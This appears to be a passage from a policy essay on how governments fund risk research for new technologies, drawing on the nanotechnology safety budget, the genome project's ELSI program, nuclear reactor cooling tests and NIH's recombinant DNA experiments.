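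If Congress had required 3 percent in 2006, or about $41 million, the agencies would have comfortably exceeded the requirement under the most generous count but missed it by two-thirds under the strictest. The agencies mislabeled projects even without a quota, and a quota would have given them a motive to do so. In a later audit, GAO found that 18 percent of the 2010 projects it reviewed were not clearly directed at risks, about the same proportion as four years earlier. It also found that the agencies still lacked detailed guidance on what to report.

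### Starting from the questions

A needs-based budget avoids the problem of the base by starting with what people need to find out. The nanotechnology program did only part of this. In September 2006, a working group of research and regulatory agencies published a list of 75 things the government needed to learn about the risks, and by August 2007 it had cut the list to 25 priorities. GAO thought this process was reasonable, but the working group could not make any agency fund an item on the list. When GAO compared the list with the 97 projects that were actually about risk, it found that they fit the broad categories and addressed the specific priorities "to varying degrees".

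In a 2006 research strategy, Maynard started from what regulators and companies needed to know and worked out which studies would provide that information. On that basis, he told Congress three times between 2006 and 2008 that the most urgent work would cost at least $50 million a year. He insisted that the money would be useful only if it went to that work, rather than to anything related to safety.

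Reported EHS spending passed $50 million in 2008 and reached $90 million in 2010, so the reported totals soon met Maynard's target. Whether the government met it in practice depends on which projects count as EHS research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies found that about a third of the reported 2006 spending went to highly relevant projects. If that proportion still held in 2010, such projects received about $31 million. The proportion may well have risen by then, but it can't be determined from the annual totals.

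Besides estimating need, Maynard also supported the 10 percent floor, with $50 million for the urgent questions and the rest for exploratory research, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a new material might do harm. By his figures, known needs justified only about a third of a $150 million floor. The rest depended on a general belief that surprises were likely, which may be sound but does not justify 10 percent over 5 or 20.

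Needs-based budgets also have weaknesses. The scientists best placed to list the research needed often hope to do it themselves, so they have reason to make the list long. An estimate also doesn't guarantee funding. Congress asked the Office of AIDS Research for a full costing but did not promise to provide that amount.

### Protection from cuts and the size of the risk

The best argument for a fixed percentage is that it lasts. NIH's share has outlasted the project it was created for, several directors and at least one White House attempt to abolish the institute that pays it. Risk research has few defenders inside an agency whose purpose is to advance a technology, so its funding could easily be cut if its value had to be argued every year. Nanotechnology safety research had no such rule, and spending on it fell from $115 million to $99 million in two years. A steady share also lets universities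 train people and keep them in the field.

A fixed percentage, however, isn't tied to the size of the risk. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly led the ELSI Working Group in 1996, called the split of 95 percent for mapping genes and 5 percent for the social consequences "particularly absurd" and asked, "What about 50:50?" Doctors were learning to diagnose genetic diseases much faster than they were learning to treat them, and Duster thought this gap was a time bomb. An even split of NHGRI's outside research budget in 2021 would have given ELSI about $218 million instead of $23 million. Neither Duster's 50 percent nor Watson's 3 percent was based on an estimate, and neither is the more recent call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. But Duster was right to ask the defenders of 5 percent to justify their figure.

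The Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of its €189 million genomics budget in 2001, or about €7.6 million, and the body it set up to run the program allocated 5 percent in 2004. Norwegian programs in biotechnology and nanotechnology allocate between 2 and 5 percent, according to Dolan and colleagues. American legislators chose 5 percent for genomics and 2 percent for engineered crops. It is very unlikely that the hazards of such different technologies all needed research costing between 2 and 5 percent of what it cost to develop them. These are probably the shares that scientists will accept, and later programs probably copied earlier ones.

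The base can also shrink while the risk grows. Federal nanotechnology spending peaked in 2010. That year, companies around the world spent more on nanotechnology research than governments for the first time, according to a consulting firm's estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Two years later, products containing nanomaterials brought in an estimated $731 billion. More workers and customers were probably coming into contact with these materials just as the public research budget began to shrink, and a fixed share of that budget would have shrunk with it. If an industry takes over a technology that the government started, a fixed percentage of public spending will tend to provide less money for risk research as more people are exposed.

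There is little evidence that the budget rule alone determines whether anyone uses the research. The ELSI program's best-documented success, the employment commission's changed position on genetic risk, came from a working group that the two agencies paid for in addition to the fixed percentage. The rule still matters indirectly, because it affects how long a program lasts and how many people it can support.

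A legislature could combine the two approaches by using a percentage as a guaranteed minimum and a costed list of questions to decide how much more to spend and on what. Maynard's proposal was close to this. It would have protected the research in lean years and allowed for more spending where the minimum was not enough. But somebody would still have to define the base for the percentage, estimate the cost of answering each question and check that projects were labelled correctly. The nanotechnology audits are a good reason not to leave all of that to the agencies that spend the money.

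## Funding by the agency that promotes the technology or by an independent body

In the genome project and much of the nanotechnology program, the agencies promoting the technology also decided which questions about its risks to fund. Critics have long argued that risk research needs an independent funder instead. They reason that a promoting agency loses if the research finds serious problems, and that the funder controls which questions are studied. They conclude that risk research under a promoting agency will avoid the questions that matter most.

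The argument that research funded by a promoting agency will understate risks depends on two assumptions. The first is that officials care more about next year's budget than about an accident that may happen after they retire, since the agency also loses, often more, if a hazard that nobody studied causes a disaster. The second is that the scientists who do the work share the agency's interests, or at least give way to them. Independent funders have interests too, since a body that exists to study danger has some reason to find it.

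### Bad news about reactor cooling

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so it had a great deal to lose from safety research. By the early 1970s, utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors. Each depended on an emergency system to flood the core with water if a main cooling pipe broke. Without that water, the fuel could melt, because it keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops.

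The division that developed new reactors also ran the commission's safety research. Its director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it burns, and thought manufacturers should do much of the safety work on ordinary reactors. The licensing staff depended on Shaw's division for experiments. The commission began planning one of these, a test of emergency cooling in a small working reactor in Idaho, by the early 1960s, but the project fell years behind schedule. The reactor first ran with a nuclear core in 1978, after the commission was abolished.

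Meanwhile, engineers in Idaho tried emergency cooling on a much smaller model with an electrically heated core. In tests around the end of 1970, steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and most of it escaped through the broken pipe. The model was too crude to show what would happen in a power plant, but the tests gave the commission reason to doubt the calculations behind its licenses. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling while continuing to license reactors.

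Opponents of several plants challenged the criteria, so the commission held a national hearing on them from January 1972 into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics from Cambridge, Massachusetts, cross-examined the commission's witnesses at length. The questioning revealed that some of the engineers on the commission's own staff and in its laboratories doubted that the evidence supported the criteria. In December 1973, the commission tightened the criteria, among other things lowering the maximum temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

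This is good evidence that an agency that promotes a technology can postpone safety questions, but weaker evidence that it avoids them altogether, because the commission paid for the tests that embarrassed it. The experts' doubts came into the open because outsiders could question them at a public hearing. An independent research fund without such a hearing might have produced the same data and left the same disagreement in internal memos.

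In 1973, before Congress acted, the commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division and into a separate one, and Shaw resigned. Congress abolished the commission the next year. The National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012), which treats the separation of regulation from development as a model for other technologies, notes that both supporters and critics of nuclear power had come to worry about the commission's double role as developer and regulator. Another motive was President Nixon's desire for a single agency to develop energy of every kind, which the oil embargo of October 1973 made urgent. Congress might therefore have separated regulation from development even if the cooling hearings had gone well.

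### The working group and the genome center

The genome project's leaders had less to fear from ethics research. A grantee's finding that insurers were misusing genetic tests would reflect badly on the insurers and only indirectly on the people mapping genes. The ELSI program is more useful for testing whether funding research gives an agency control over the questions researchers ask, because the genome center funded two kinds of ethics work and had much more control over one than the other.

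The funding agency had relatively little control over the ELSI grants. Outside reviewers judged the proposals, and the winners could publish what they liked. According to Juengst, several grantees used this freedom to study the genome project itself, including how it set priorities and which metaphors its scientists used to promote it. After one review meeting, a geneticist remarked that no other federal science program "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst mentions one case of political interference, in which a conference grant was cancelled after reviewers had approved it. The cancellation provoked a national controversy, and the grant was back in place by 1996. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, still refused to seek ELSI money because it feared for the independence of its views.

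The program still excluded some questions. Juengst concedes that it could not compare the genome project with other uses of public money. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, thought that whether to go ahead with the project at all might be the most important policy question, but it received no priority rating at a 1991 workshop on the research agenda. They did not object, because they thought the project should not fund a judgment of its own worth. Their position is sensible, but it means that such a judgment needs another funder.

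An outside group that reviewed the grants in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses. According to Dolan and colleagues, the reviewers thought NIH's standard research grant might be the reason. If so, the grant format narrowed the research without anyone at the genome center having to suppress a question.

The ELSI Working Group, which advised the program from 1989, had much less protection than the grantees. Hanna explains that, apart from its chair, its members were technically temporary consultants whom the genome center's director could dismiss at will. Juengst adds that, under the federal law on advisory committees, the group did not exist between its meetings. Yet it acted somewhat like a commission. It set up task forces on insurance and privacy, and later one on genetic testing, and it questioned the employment commission about disability law. Some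 genome scientists thought it had strayed too far from their work. When the insurance task force called for universal health coverage, one of them said the group should "let Hillary pay for it" if it wanted to reform health care.

Congress, by contrast, worried that the group had too little authority. At a hearing in October 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked Bernadine Healy, then NIH director, what would happen to a recommendation that needed legislation. Healy said the findings would be public and the group was "quite independent". But a proposal would have to pass through the health department and, if appropriate, the White House and its budget office before the administration could support it.

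In April 1992, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the ELSI programs supported academic research well but had no process for presenting timely, authoritative and independent policy advice. It also thought the working group was too narrow to make policy. Hanna notes, for example, that the group worked on insurance with no members from the insurance industry and none representing consumers or employers. The committee recommended a separate advisory commission, which would get part of the ELSI grant money, but Congress did not set it up.

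Francis Collins, who took over the genome center in 1993, tried to make the existing group do more of this work. He argued that it should become a proper policymaking body, paid for two professional staff from the budget for his own new laboratories, and added clinicians, members of the public and genome scientists to the group. Juengst, who was leaving NIH at about this time, thought this was a mistake. He believed the group could not become a real commission and that promising otherwise could only disappoint people.

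The arrangement broke down early in 1996, when Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Lori Andrews, who had chaired the group since 1995, resigned in February. She complained that the center was interfering with the group's budget and public positions, and said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without the group's nomination or vote. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but conceded that there were "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". He was right about the group's legal position, which was what critics of the arrangement objected to.

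That April, Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to evaluate the working group. The committee reported in December that the group was integral to the genome project but had a mandate "too broad to be satisfied by any single body". It recommended that NIH coordinate its own work on research ethics, that a smaller committee oversee the ELSI grants, and that a new committee in the office of the health secretary take over public policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned in expectation of the change. Since 1997, three advisory bodies have succeeded the group, mainly to review the grants and suggest priorities.

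Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of this. In the first, Collins used the evaluation to replace a group that was setting an agenda NIH did not share with advisers who had less influence. In the second, the evaluation moved the policy work to bodies better placed to do it, such as the health secretary's advisory committees on genetics and the national bioethics commissions of the following years. Dolan and colleagues let the reader decide whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning. Both directed the ELSI program, so they knew it well but are not neutral.

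The evaluation began about two months after Andrews left, which makes it hard to accept that it was "routine." But the committee's main idea, to move policy to a higher and more independent level, was close to what the House had wanted in 1992, so its members could have reached it without prompting from Collins. The second reading is also supported by the success of one of the later committees, which wrote the report that became evidence in the Myriad patent case. However, that committee closed in 2011, and Dolan and colleagues doubt that many of the successor bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

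The group had no means of resisting Collins, whatever he intended. If his motives were good, the group was lucky, because its design would not have protected it from a director with bad ones.

Watson's alleged remark about wanting a group that would "talk and talk" also comes from Andrews. By her account, he told the same genetics policy meeting that if the group did act, he wanted it to get things wrong, and that he had wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, to lead it. This sounds at least partly like a joke, and it comes from someone who had left after a bitter dispute. It also fits badly with what a member of the group told Hanna in an interview, that Watson felt strongly that the group should include Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist skeptical of the genome project.

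### Two jobs in the nanotechnology program

Nanotechnology had no single director who could veto a safety project, because each agency controlled its own spending. According to estimates in the National Academies' 2009 *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology*, the National Science Foundation, which exists mainly to advance science, supplied $29.2 million of the $58.6 million for safety research in 2008. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, whose job is to protect people, together supplied $15.6 million.

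The 2009 reviewers worried that the same initiative both promoted nanotechnology and coordinated research on its risks. They called for "a clear separation of accountability" between the two, so that public health would get proper priority. They also suspected that agencies were choosing safety projects to suit their existing capabilities rather than the country's research needs. The Environmental Defense Fund (2008) had found a project called "Diffraction Studies of Glasses, Liquids, and Nanoclusters" on the government's list of risk research.

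The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009) disputed much of the review's criticism. It said that officials had published their research priorities in 2006 and 2007, before they had data on the projects funded in 2006, so existing projects could not have determined the priorities. It listed public meetings and comment periods to rebut the charge that officials had ignored outsiders. On accountability, it replied that the director of the White House science office was ultimately responsible for all nanotechnology research, including safety research, and that recommending a separate authority was outside the reviewers' assignment.

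The point about dates is fair, although officials can also write a list of priorities with their current laboratories in mind. The answer on accountability is weak because the White House science director was responsible for the breadth of federal research, and the reviewers were complaining that one person was answerable for both jobs.

Still, there is little direct evidence that the wish to promote nanotechnology distorted the safety research. One of the two agencies behind the mislabeled projects of 2006 was the occupational safety institute, which had no stake in selling nanotechnology. Both agencies may have found it easier to count work they were already doing, and an independent funder could easily do the same. The 2009 reviewers called the conflict between promotion and safety a "false dichotomy" but thought it still needed managing.

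Officials responded to some of the criticism. The White House science office named a coordinator for safety research, and the initiative held four public workshops before drafting a new strategy and accounted for its safety spending more clearly. But a National Research Council committee reviewed the subject again in 2012 and found that the coordinator had no power over budgets and mainly formalized work that the safety working group already did. The nanotechnology provisions that Congress dropped in 2010 would have required a senior White House science official to oversee the safety plan and its budget priorities.

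The 2012 committee wanted each agency to give promotion and safety to different offices, whose heads would have equal rank and report to the agency's leadership. It did not ask for a new agency. Scientists trained in health or environmental science would judge whether a project was really about risk. A year later, in the National Academies' *Going Beyond Green*, the committee conceded that wholly separate budgets and management might be unrealistic unless Congress changed the law. It suggested putting one agency with a health or environmental mission in charge and creating an ombudsman for complaints about bias. According to Kramer's *Wanted* (2013), the committee found little progress in separating promotion from safety.

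### Reasons to stay close

The same committee wanted safety researchers and developers to have separate managers but to keep talking to each other. Both groups study the same properties, such as high reactivity, so each needs to know what the other has found.

The genome project is a good example of how being close to the scientists can help. In 1995, its scientists were preparing to build the reference human genome mostly from one person's DNA. They saw no great problem because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI specialists pointed out that if anyone identified the donor, the published sequence could expose that person and their relatives to discrimination. According to Boyer and McEwen, project staff and geneticists then worked out a way to recruit more donors with proper consent, and the two agencies issued guidance on it in 1996. This slowed the work, and geneticists had mixed feelings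 about it at first. An outside commission might have reached the same view, but perhaps not until the sequencing was well under way.

Juengst describes a similar case in family studies, in which geneticists trace a disease through many relatives. At a 1991 ELSI conference, scientists and patients raised questions that the federal rules did not cover, such as whether a researcher may use one family member to recruit another. A second meeting, in 1992, showed that each research team had devised its own answers. By 1993, the NIH office that interprets the rules had written a new chapter for the guidebook it supplied to every research review board in the country. An alliance of patient groups turned the chapter into questions for families to ask researchers. The working group had not listed any of this work among its priorities.

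Juengst defended a grant program over a commission. He called the ELSI program an "un-commission", meaning a lasting community of scholars who know the science and can take up unforeseen problems. Commissions "come and go", he wrote, and are captive to politics while they exist. Grantees can follow a subject for as long as the money lasts, and they have more freedom to publish unwelcome conclusions. His argument is strongest where the genome center could change its own practices or those of the researchers it funded. It is less convincing for insurance or patents, because nobody in those fields has to read what the scholars publish.

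Independent bodies can be fragile. The ELSI program is still running, but two that Congress created have closed. Congress set up its own bioethics board in 1985 and defunded it within about five years, largely because of disputes over abortion. The Office of Technology Assessment lasted longer. Congress set it up in 1972 to get advice on science and technology from outside the executive branch, and it wrote hundreds of reports, including one of the planning studies that had warned about genetic discrimination. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to cut Congress's own spending, saving about $20 million a year.

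The office's independence from the agencies it assessed did not help it, because it depended on a yearly vote in Congress and no industry or agency needed its reports to do business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose research office is equally separate from the promoting agency, has survived for half a century. Nobody can run a US power reactor without its license, so Congress can't abolish it as easily. Independent research probably lasts longer when the organization doing it also does other work that people need.

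Dolan and colleagues think agencies outside NIH should make national science policy, but they also point out that such agencies had almost no literature to use before the ELSI program. On that view, the promoting agency can keep funding the research as long as another body is clearly responsible for turning it into policy.

Agencies can also divide the research itself. In the mid-1980s, inspectors found very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes in Pennsylvania. Congress put EPA in charge, but the Department of Energy had the experts on radiation, and the two agencies quarreled. Under a 1987 agreement, EPA studied how to measure and reduce radon in homes, while the Energy Department did basic research on exposure and health effects. The 2012 committee considered this a useful model. This case was easier than most, though, because radon is not a technology that either agency promoted.

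### Shared funding under an independent board

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution, receives money from both a regulator and the industry it regulates. As of 2013, EPA and the motor vehicle industry each paid half of its budget, according to Kramer. A board independent of both governs the institute. One committee of scientists selects the studies, another reviews the results, and the institute publishes its findings whether or not the sponsors like them.

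Its best-known contribution to air quality rules began with a dispute over data. In 1997, EPA set the first national limits on fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometers across, relying heavily on two studies that had followed large groups of adults for years. One, by researchers at Harvard, covered about 8,000 people in six cities and found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The other used American Cancer Society data on more than half a million people. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

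Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent check. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, and gave it access to the data. The team first compared samples of the data with the original records and repeated the published calculations. For the six cities, it got 28 percent instead of 26. It then tried many other statistical models and tested other possible explanations, such as income, climate and other pollutants. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, although it was stronger among people with less education. Sulfur dioxide was also associated with deaths.

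The institute published the reanalysis in 2000. EPA used it in its next review of the limits, and in 2006 the agency kept the annual limit and cut the daily one nearly in half. The reanalysis probably removed the best scientific reason for weakening the 1997 rule. The rule might have survived without it, since the industry's main legal challenge, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2001, did not depend on the quality of the data. A reanalysis by either EPA or the car industry would not have persuaded the other.

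Several people suggested creating a similar institute for nanotechnology. Skeptics replied that nanotechnology involved a much wider range of research, many different industries and agencies, and materials that companies wanted to keep secret. Nanomaterial companies may also have had less reason to take part. Carmakers knew that EPA would keep setting limits whether or not they helped pay for the science, so they had good reason to want it done well. Most makers of nanomaterials faced no comparable rules. By 2013, the National Academies committee had found little or no progress toward effective partnerships with industry.

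## Research on the technology itself or on its consequences

Whoever pays for risk research also has to decide what it should cover. People who call for "upstream" research usually want it to start early, to cover the hazards of the technology itself, and to leave researchers free to ask whether the work should go ahead. A program can have any one of these qualities without the others.

The reactor cooling tests in Idaho dealt directly with a hazard of the technology, but utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors by the time engineers ran the tests. The ELSI program began more than a decade before anyone had a complete human genome, but it mostly studied what doctors, insurers and employers might do with genetic information. Neither program had the job of asking whether the country should build the reactors or map the genome.

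Whether research is early also depends on the decision it is supposed to affect. The first ELSI grants came early enough to influence how doctors would use most genetic tests, but too late to influence whether to start the genome project, which Congress was already funding.

### Could gene splicing make cancer contagious?

NIH's experiments on recombinant DNA are the clearest case of early research on a technology's own hazards. In 1974, prominent biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, including splicing DNA from tumor viruses into DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. If bacteria carrying a tumor virus's genes escaped and settled in people, cancer might in effect become an infectious disease.

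Nobody knew how likely this was, and the precautions made it harder to find out. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace the pause with containment rules. Fredrickson, NIH's director for most of the controversy, wrote in a memoir that these rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". NIH's 1976 guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory up to airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves. They also set levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

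A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH tested the fear with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumors in hamsters. Polyoma was a good choice because a tiny amount will infect a mouse, which then makes antibodies that are easy to detect. The team worked in a high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former biological weapons center in Maryland. A local resident sued to stop the experiment, but a federal judge refused to block it.

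The researchers first needed to know how infectious the virus's DNA was alone. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. Even so, injecting a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse. But mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

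In the main experiment, the team spliced the polyoma genome into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a weakened form of *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain. They then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some other preparations did infect mice, such as injections of viral DNA that the team cut back out of the plasmid. Injected phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, could also infect mice if they carried two copies of the polyoma genome end to end, though much less efficiently than polyoma itself.

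For the feared accident to happen, the bacteria would have to survive in an animal, release the viral DNA in a usable form and get it into the animal's cells. The experiment suggested that at least one of these steps would very likely fail. Splicing the virus into these bacteria seemed to make it much less dangerous than the natural virus, which laboratories already handled with lighter precautions.

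### What the results changed

Much of the relaxation of NIH's guidelines came before the polyoma study, which often gets credit for it. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH then published two rounds of proposals for public comment, and in December 1978 it issued a major revision that lowered the required containment for experiments in general and exempted those with the least potential for harm. The polyoma team published its first results the following March. NIH officials may well have heard about the results earlier, since the researchers worked at NIH, but Talbot, himself an NIH official, describes the Falmouth consensus and later scientific meetings as the steps that led to the revision.

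The results did come in time for the next big change. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments using K-12, the host in about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Many of the scientists who used K-12 could now notify a local review board instead of sending NIH the details of their experiments. Talbot writes that NIH's risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes to the guidelines over time.

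This is decent evidence that NIH used the research, but weaker evidence that the research was decisive. Many scientists were already pressing for looser rules. Even Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, worried by the beginning of 1979 that NIH was relaxing them too slowly. NIH would probably have lowered the K-12 requirements without the polyoma study, though perhaps later and against more opposition. The polyoma team had tried to cause an infection and mostly failed, which gave NIH experimental evidence in addition to the Falmouth workshop's expert opinion about contagious cancer.

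The study also got little help from a standing program. NIH proposed its formal plan for risk research in April 1979, a month after the first polyoma papers appeared. Scientists designed the experiment to address one specific fear that was holding up a large amount of research, so people were waiting for the answer.

It also helped that the guidelines had become easy to change. The 1976 version had no clear procedure for revising them. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on NIH's recombinant DNA committee, suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the rules. Under the 1978 version, anyone could propose a change, and NIH would publish the proposal for comment and bring it to its advisory committee at an open meeting. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. Walters estimates that the whole episode set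 recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most.

### Objections to the experiment

Critics objected that the team had used bacteria unlikely to do harm. In 1976, a committee of NIH virologists had discussed which bacteria to use. Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, later found a transcript in an archive at MIT. According to a column on Grist, an environmental news site, one participant admitted that known pathogens made more sense scientifically but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and Wright titled her history of the controversy *Molecular Politics*.

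The columnist goes further and accuses the scientists of fudging the test. The columnist also claims that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumors and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The claim about publication is doubtful as stated, because the team published its tumor tests in hamsters in *Science* in September 1979. The column is a polemic and reports Wright's findings secondhand, so its quotations from the meeting are more useful than the conclusions it draws from them.

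The choice of weakened bacteria is easier to defend if the aim was to find out whether experiments were safe under the existing guidelines, which required such bacteria for riskier work. The test gives less support for relaxing the guidelines, because the relaxed rules let more scientists use ordinary K-12, and a test on a weakened strain can't show that a sturdier one is safe. NIH needed other evidence for that change, such as the findings discussed at Falmouth.

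It was also unclear how far anyone could generalize from one virus in one species of bacterium. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned in *Nature* in 1979 whether the experiments had assessed all the risks. Experiments with polyoma could provide little evidence about bacteria that made a toxin or a hormone, for example, or about microbes released on purpose into soil. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard. This is good evidence that routine laboratory work was safe, probably better than the polyoma study, but nobody had it when NIH needed to decide.

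Some critics complained instead that the scientists had reduced a political question to a technical one. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an open letter to the Asilomar conference from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The group compared letting molecular biologists regulate themselves to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. Some members also feared that the technique would lead to human genetic engineering and a new eugenics, a concern that experiments on mice could not address. When biologists called for the 1974 pause, they asked whether some of the work should go ahead at all, but by the time NIH was paying for risk experiments, the question was mostly how much containment to require.

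### The ELSI topics of 1990

The genome project's ethics program began with very open questions. Its first call for proposals, in March 1989, asked what concerns the research raised for society and individuals, what could be learned from precedents, and what the policy alternatives were. Dolan and colleagues reproduce this list and the nine topics that replaced it in 1990:

- fairness in insurance, employment, criminal justice and other areas
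- how individuals and society respond to genetic information
- privacy and confidentiality
- genetic counseling and testing, including tests for conditions with no treatment
- reproductive decisions
- the introduction of genetics into medical practice
- past misuses of genetics, especially eugenics
- commercialization and access to data
- philosophical questions, such as the definition of disease

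Most of these topics assume that scientists will produce the genetic information and concern what other people will do with it. History and philosophy left more room for doubts about the project itself. But a workshop in January 1991 reduced the agenda to four priorities and dropped history. The first was "when and how" doctors should introduce new genetic tests, which assumes that they should.

Juengst accepts that the program took the value of genome research for granted. In his view, it answered the question a conscientious genome scientist would ask, which is how to do valuable work responsibly. He also quotes Eric Lander, a leading genome scientist, who was asked at the 1991 workshop whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology. Lander replied that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics".

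Several critics, including bioethicists, thought this was a serious problem. The program paid scholars to study what might happen after the project succeeded, so fewer of them might ask whether it deserved its budget. Some suspected an attempt to buy off people who would otherwise have objected. Boyer and McEwen report in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that critics pointed to the first list of topics, which left out whether the project should get so much money given so many other priorities.

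The list supports this complaint, but it can't show that the money changed what scholars wrote. By September 1991, the genome center had funded 25 ELSI grants and ten conferences, which was a lot of new work for a small field. But many of these scholars might never have studied the genome project without a grant, and some grantees criticized it. Bioethics may have lost more by neglecting other subjects, such as access to ordinary medical care. Juengst concedes that the program might have drawn attention to issues that did not merit top priority, but says genome scientists had no reason to see that as their problem.

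Research on consequences could still change what people did, as the ELSI program's studies of cystic fibrosis testing show. The program brought the seven research teams together regularly to compare notes and avoid duplicating work. Their results informed a 1997 NIH conference, and a society of obstetricians and a society of medical geneticists based practice guidelines on the conference's recommendations. Boyer and McEwen call this the first direct use of ELSI research in clinical policy.

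These studies resembled the polyoma experiment. The test already existed, doctors had to decide whether to offer it, and researchers could measure how patients reacted. Critics found much of the early conceptual work too speculative to influence anyone. But Boyer and McEwen point out that some of it has proved useful, such as studies of genetic enhancement that seemed fanciful in the 1990s and now inform debates about gene editing. Work on discrimination also contributed to the 2008 act.

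### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a problem that complicates the case for early research. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in it and users depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. Researchers who start early may therefore study the wrong things, but if they wait for better information, their findings may come too late to matter.

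Recombinant DNA was an acute case of the first half of this dilemma. The scientists at Asilomar had to rank hazards that nobody had observed, and they would have learned the most from the experiments they considered most dangerous. NIH resolved this by allowing a few such experiments under extreme containment. This worked because the feared accident was a physical event that researchers could try to cause in mice. NIH could also tighten or loosen its rules quickly, since most of the scientists depended on federal grants. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, and the revised guidelines come close to this.

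However, no experiment in 1977 would have shown the polyoma team how gene splicing would change farming or the drug industry, or how gene patents would affect patients. A research program confined to laboratory hazards would have missed these wider effects.

The ELSI program was meant to cover such effects, but it had less evidence to work with. In 1990, researchers could ask people how they would feel about a test for a future disease risk, but they could not observe how insurers would use tests that did not exist. However, the program had more time, because few insurers or employers had built their businesses around genetic information. Congress could still restrict the use of that information in 2008 without forcing them to give up much. But once scientists had published the human genome sequence, nobody could take it back, and any research on whether to produce it would have had to come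 before the ELSI program existed.

Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a reason to time research according to the type of effect. Researchers can often test for a physical hazard before a technology spreads, as the polyoma team did. But they can only guess at many social effects until people start using the technology, so they need to study those effects again later. A lasting program like ELSI can do this better than a single round of early grants, provided it revises its questions as the evidence comes in.

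### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, who had studied what nanotechnology programs could learn from ELSI, tried to influence research after it was funded but before it led to a product, an approach he called "midstream modulation". For nearly three years in the 2000s, he worked alongside engineers in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. He attended their meetings and regularly talked with them about decisions they were making, such as which materials to use.

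Fisher based these conversations on four questions: what decision or opportunity the researcher faced, what considerations mattered, what the alternatives were, and what outcomes might follow. The idea was that social and ethical considerations already affect research, usually without anyone noticing, and that researchers who became aware of them might deliberately choose something else.

The larger version, Socio-Technical Integration Research, began in 2009 with money from the National Science Foundation. Under the original design, ten doctoral students each worked in two laboratories, for about twelve weeks at a time, in North America, Europe and Asia. The students recorded how the scientists made decisions, then used Fisher's prompts and looked for changes. Fisher and his colleagues reported that some scientists improved their safety practices or changed their experiments, and that some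 found new technical ideas in the conversations. Many also became more aware of the values behind their choices.

These results are encouraging because they concern actual decisions and the students could compare what researchers did before and after the conversations. But the laboratories had agreed to take part, which probably selected for open-minded scientists. The students were also recording changes they were trying to cause. In twelve weeks they could see a new way of handling waste, but not whether the laboratory's eventual products were any safer or fairer.

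A visiting researcher is also badly placed to suggest closing the laboratory. Karabin and colleagues make a similar criticism of embedded ethics, in which ethicists or social scientists join a technical project and work with its scientists. They distinguish this from ethics research that runs in parallel with the science and from hiring an ethicist as a consultant. Drawing on documents, news coverage and interviews, they argue that embedding in US genomics grew out of efforts to contain the ELSI program and narrowed the topics and methods open to ELSI researchers.

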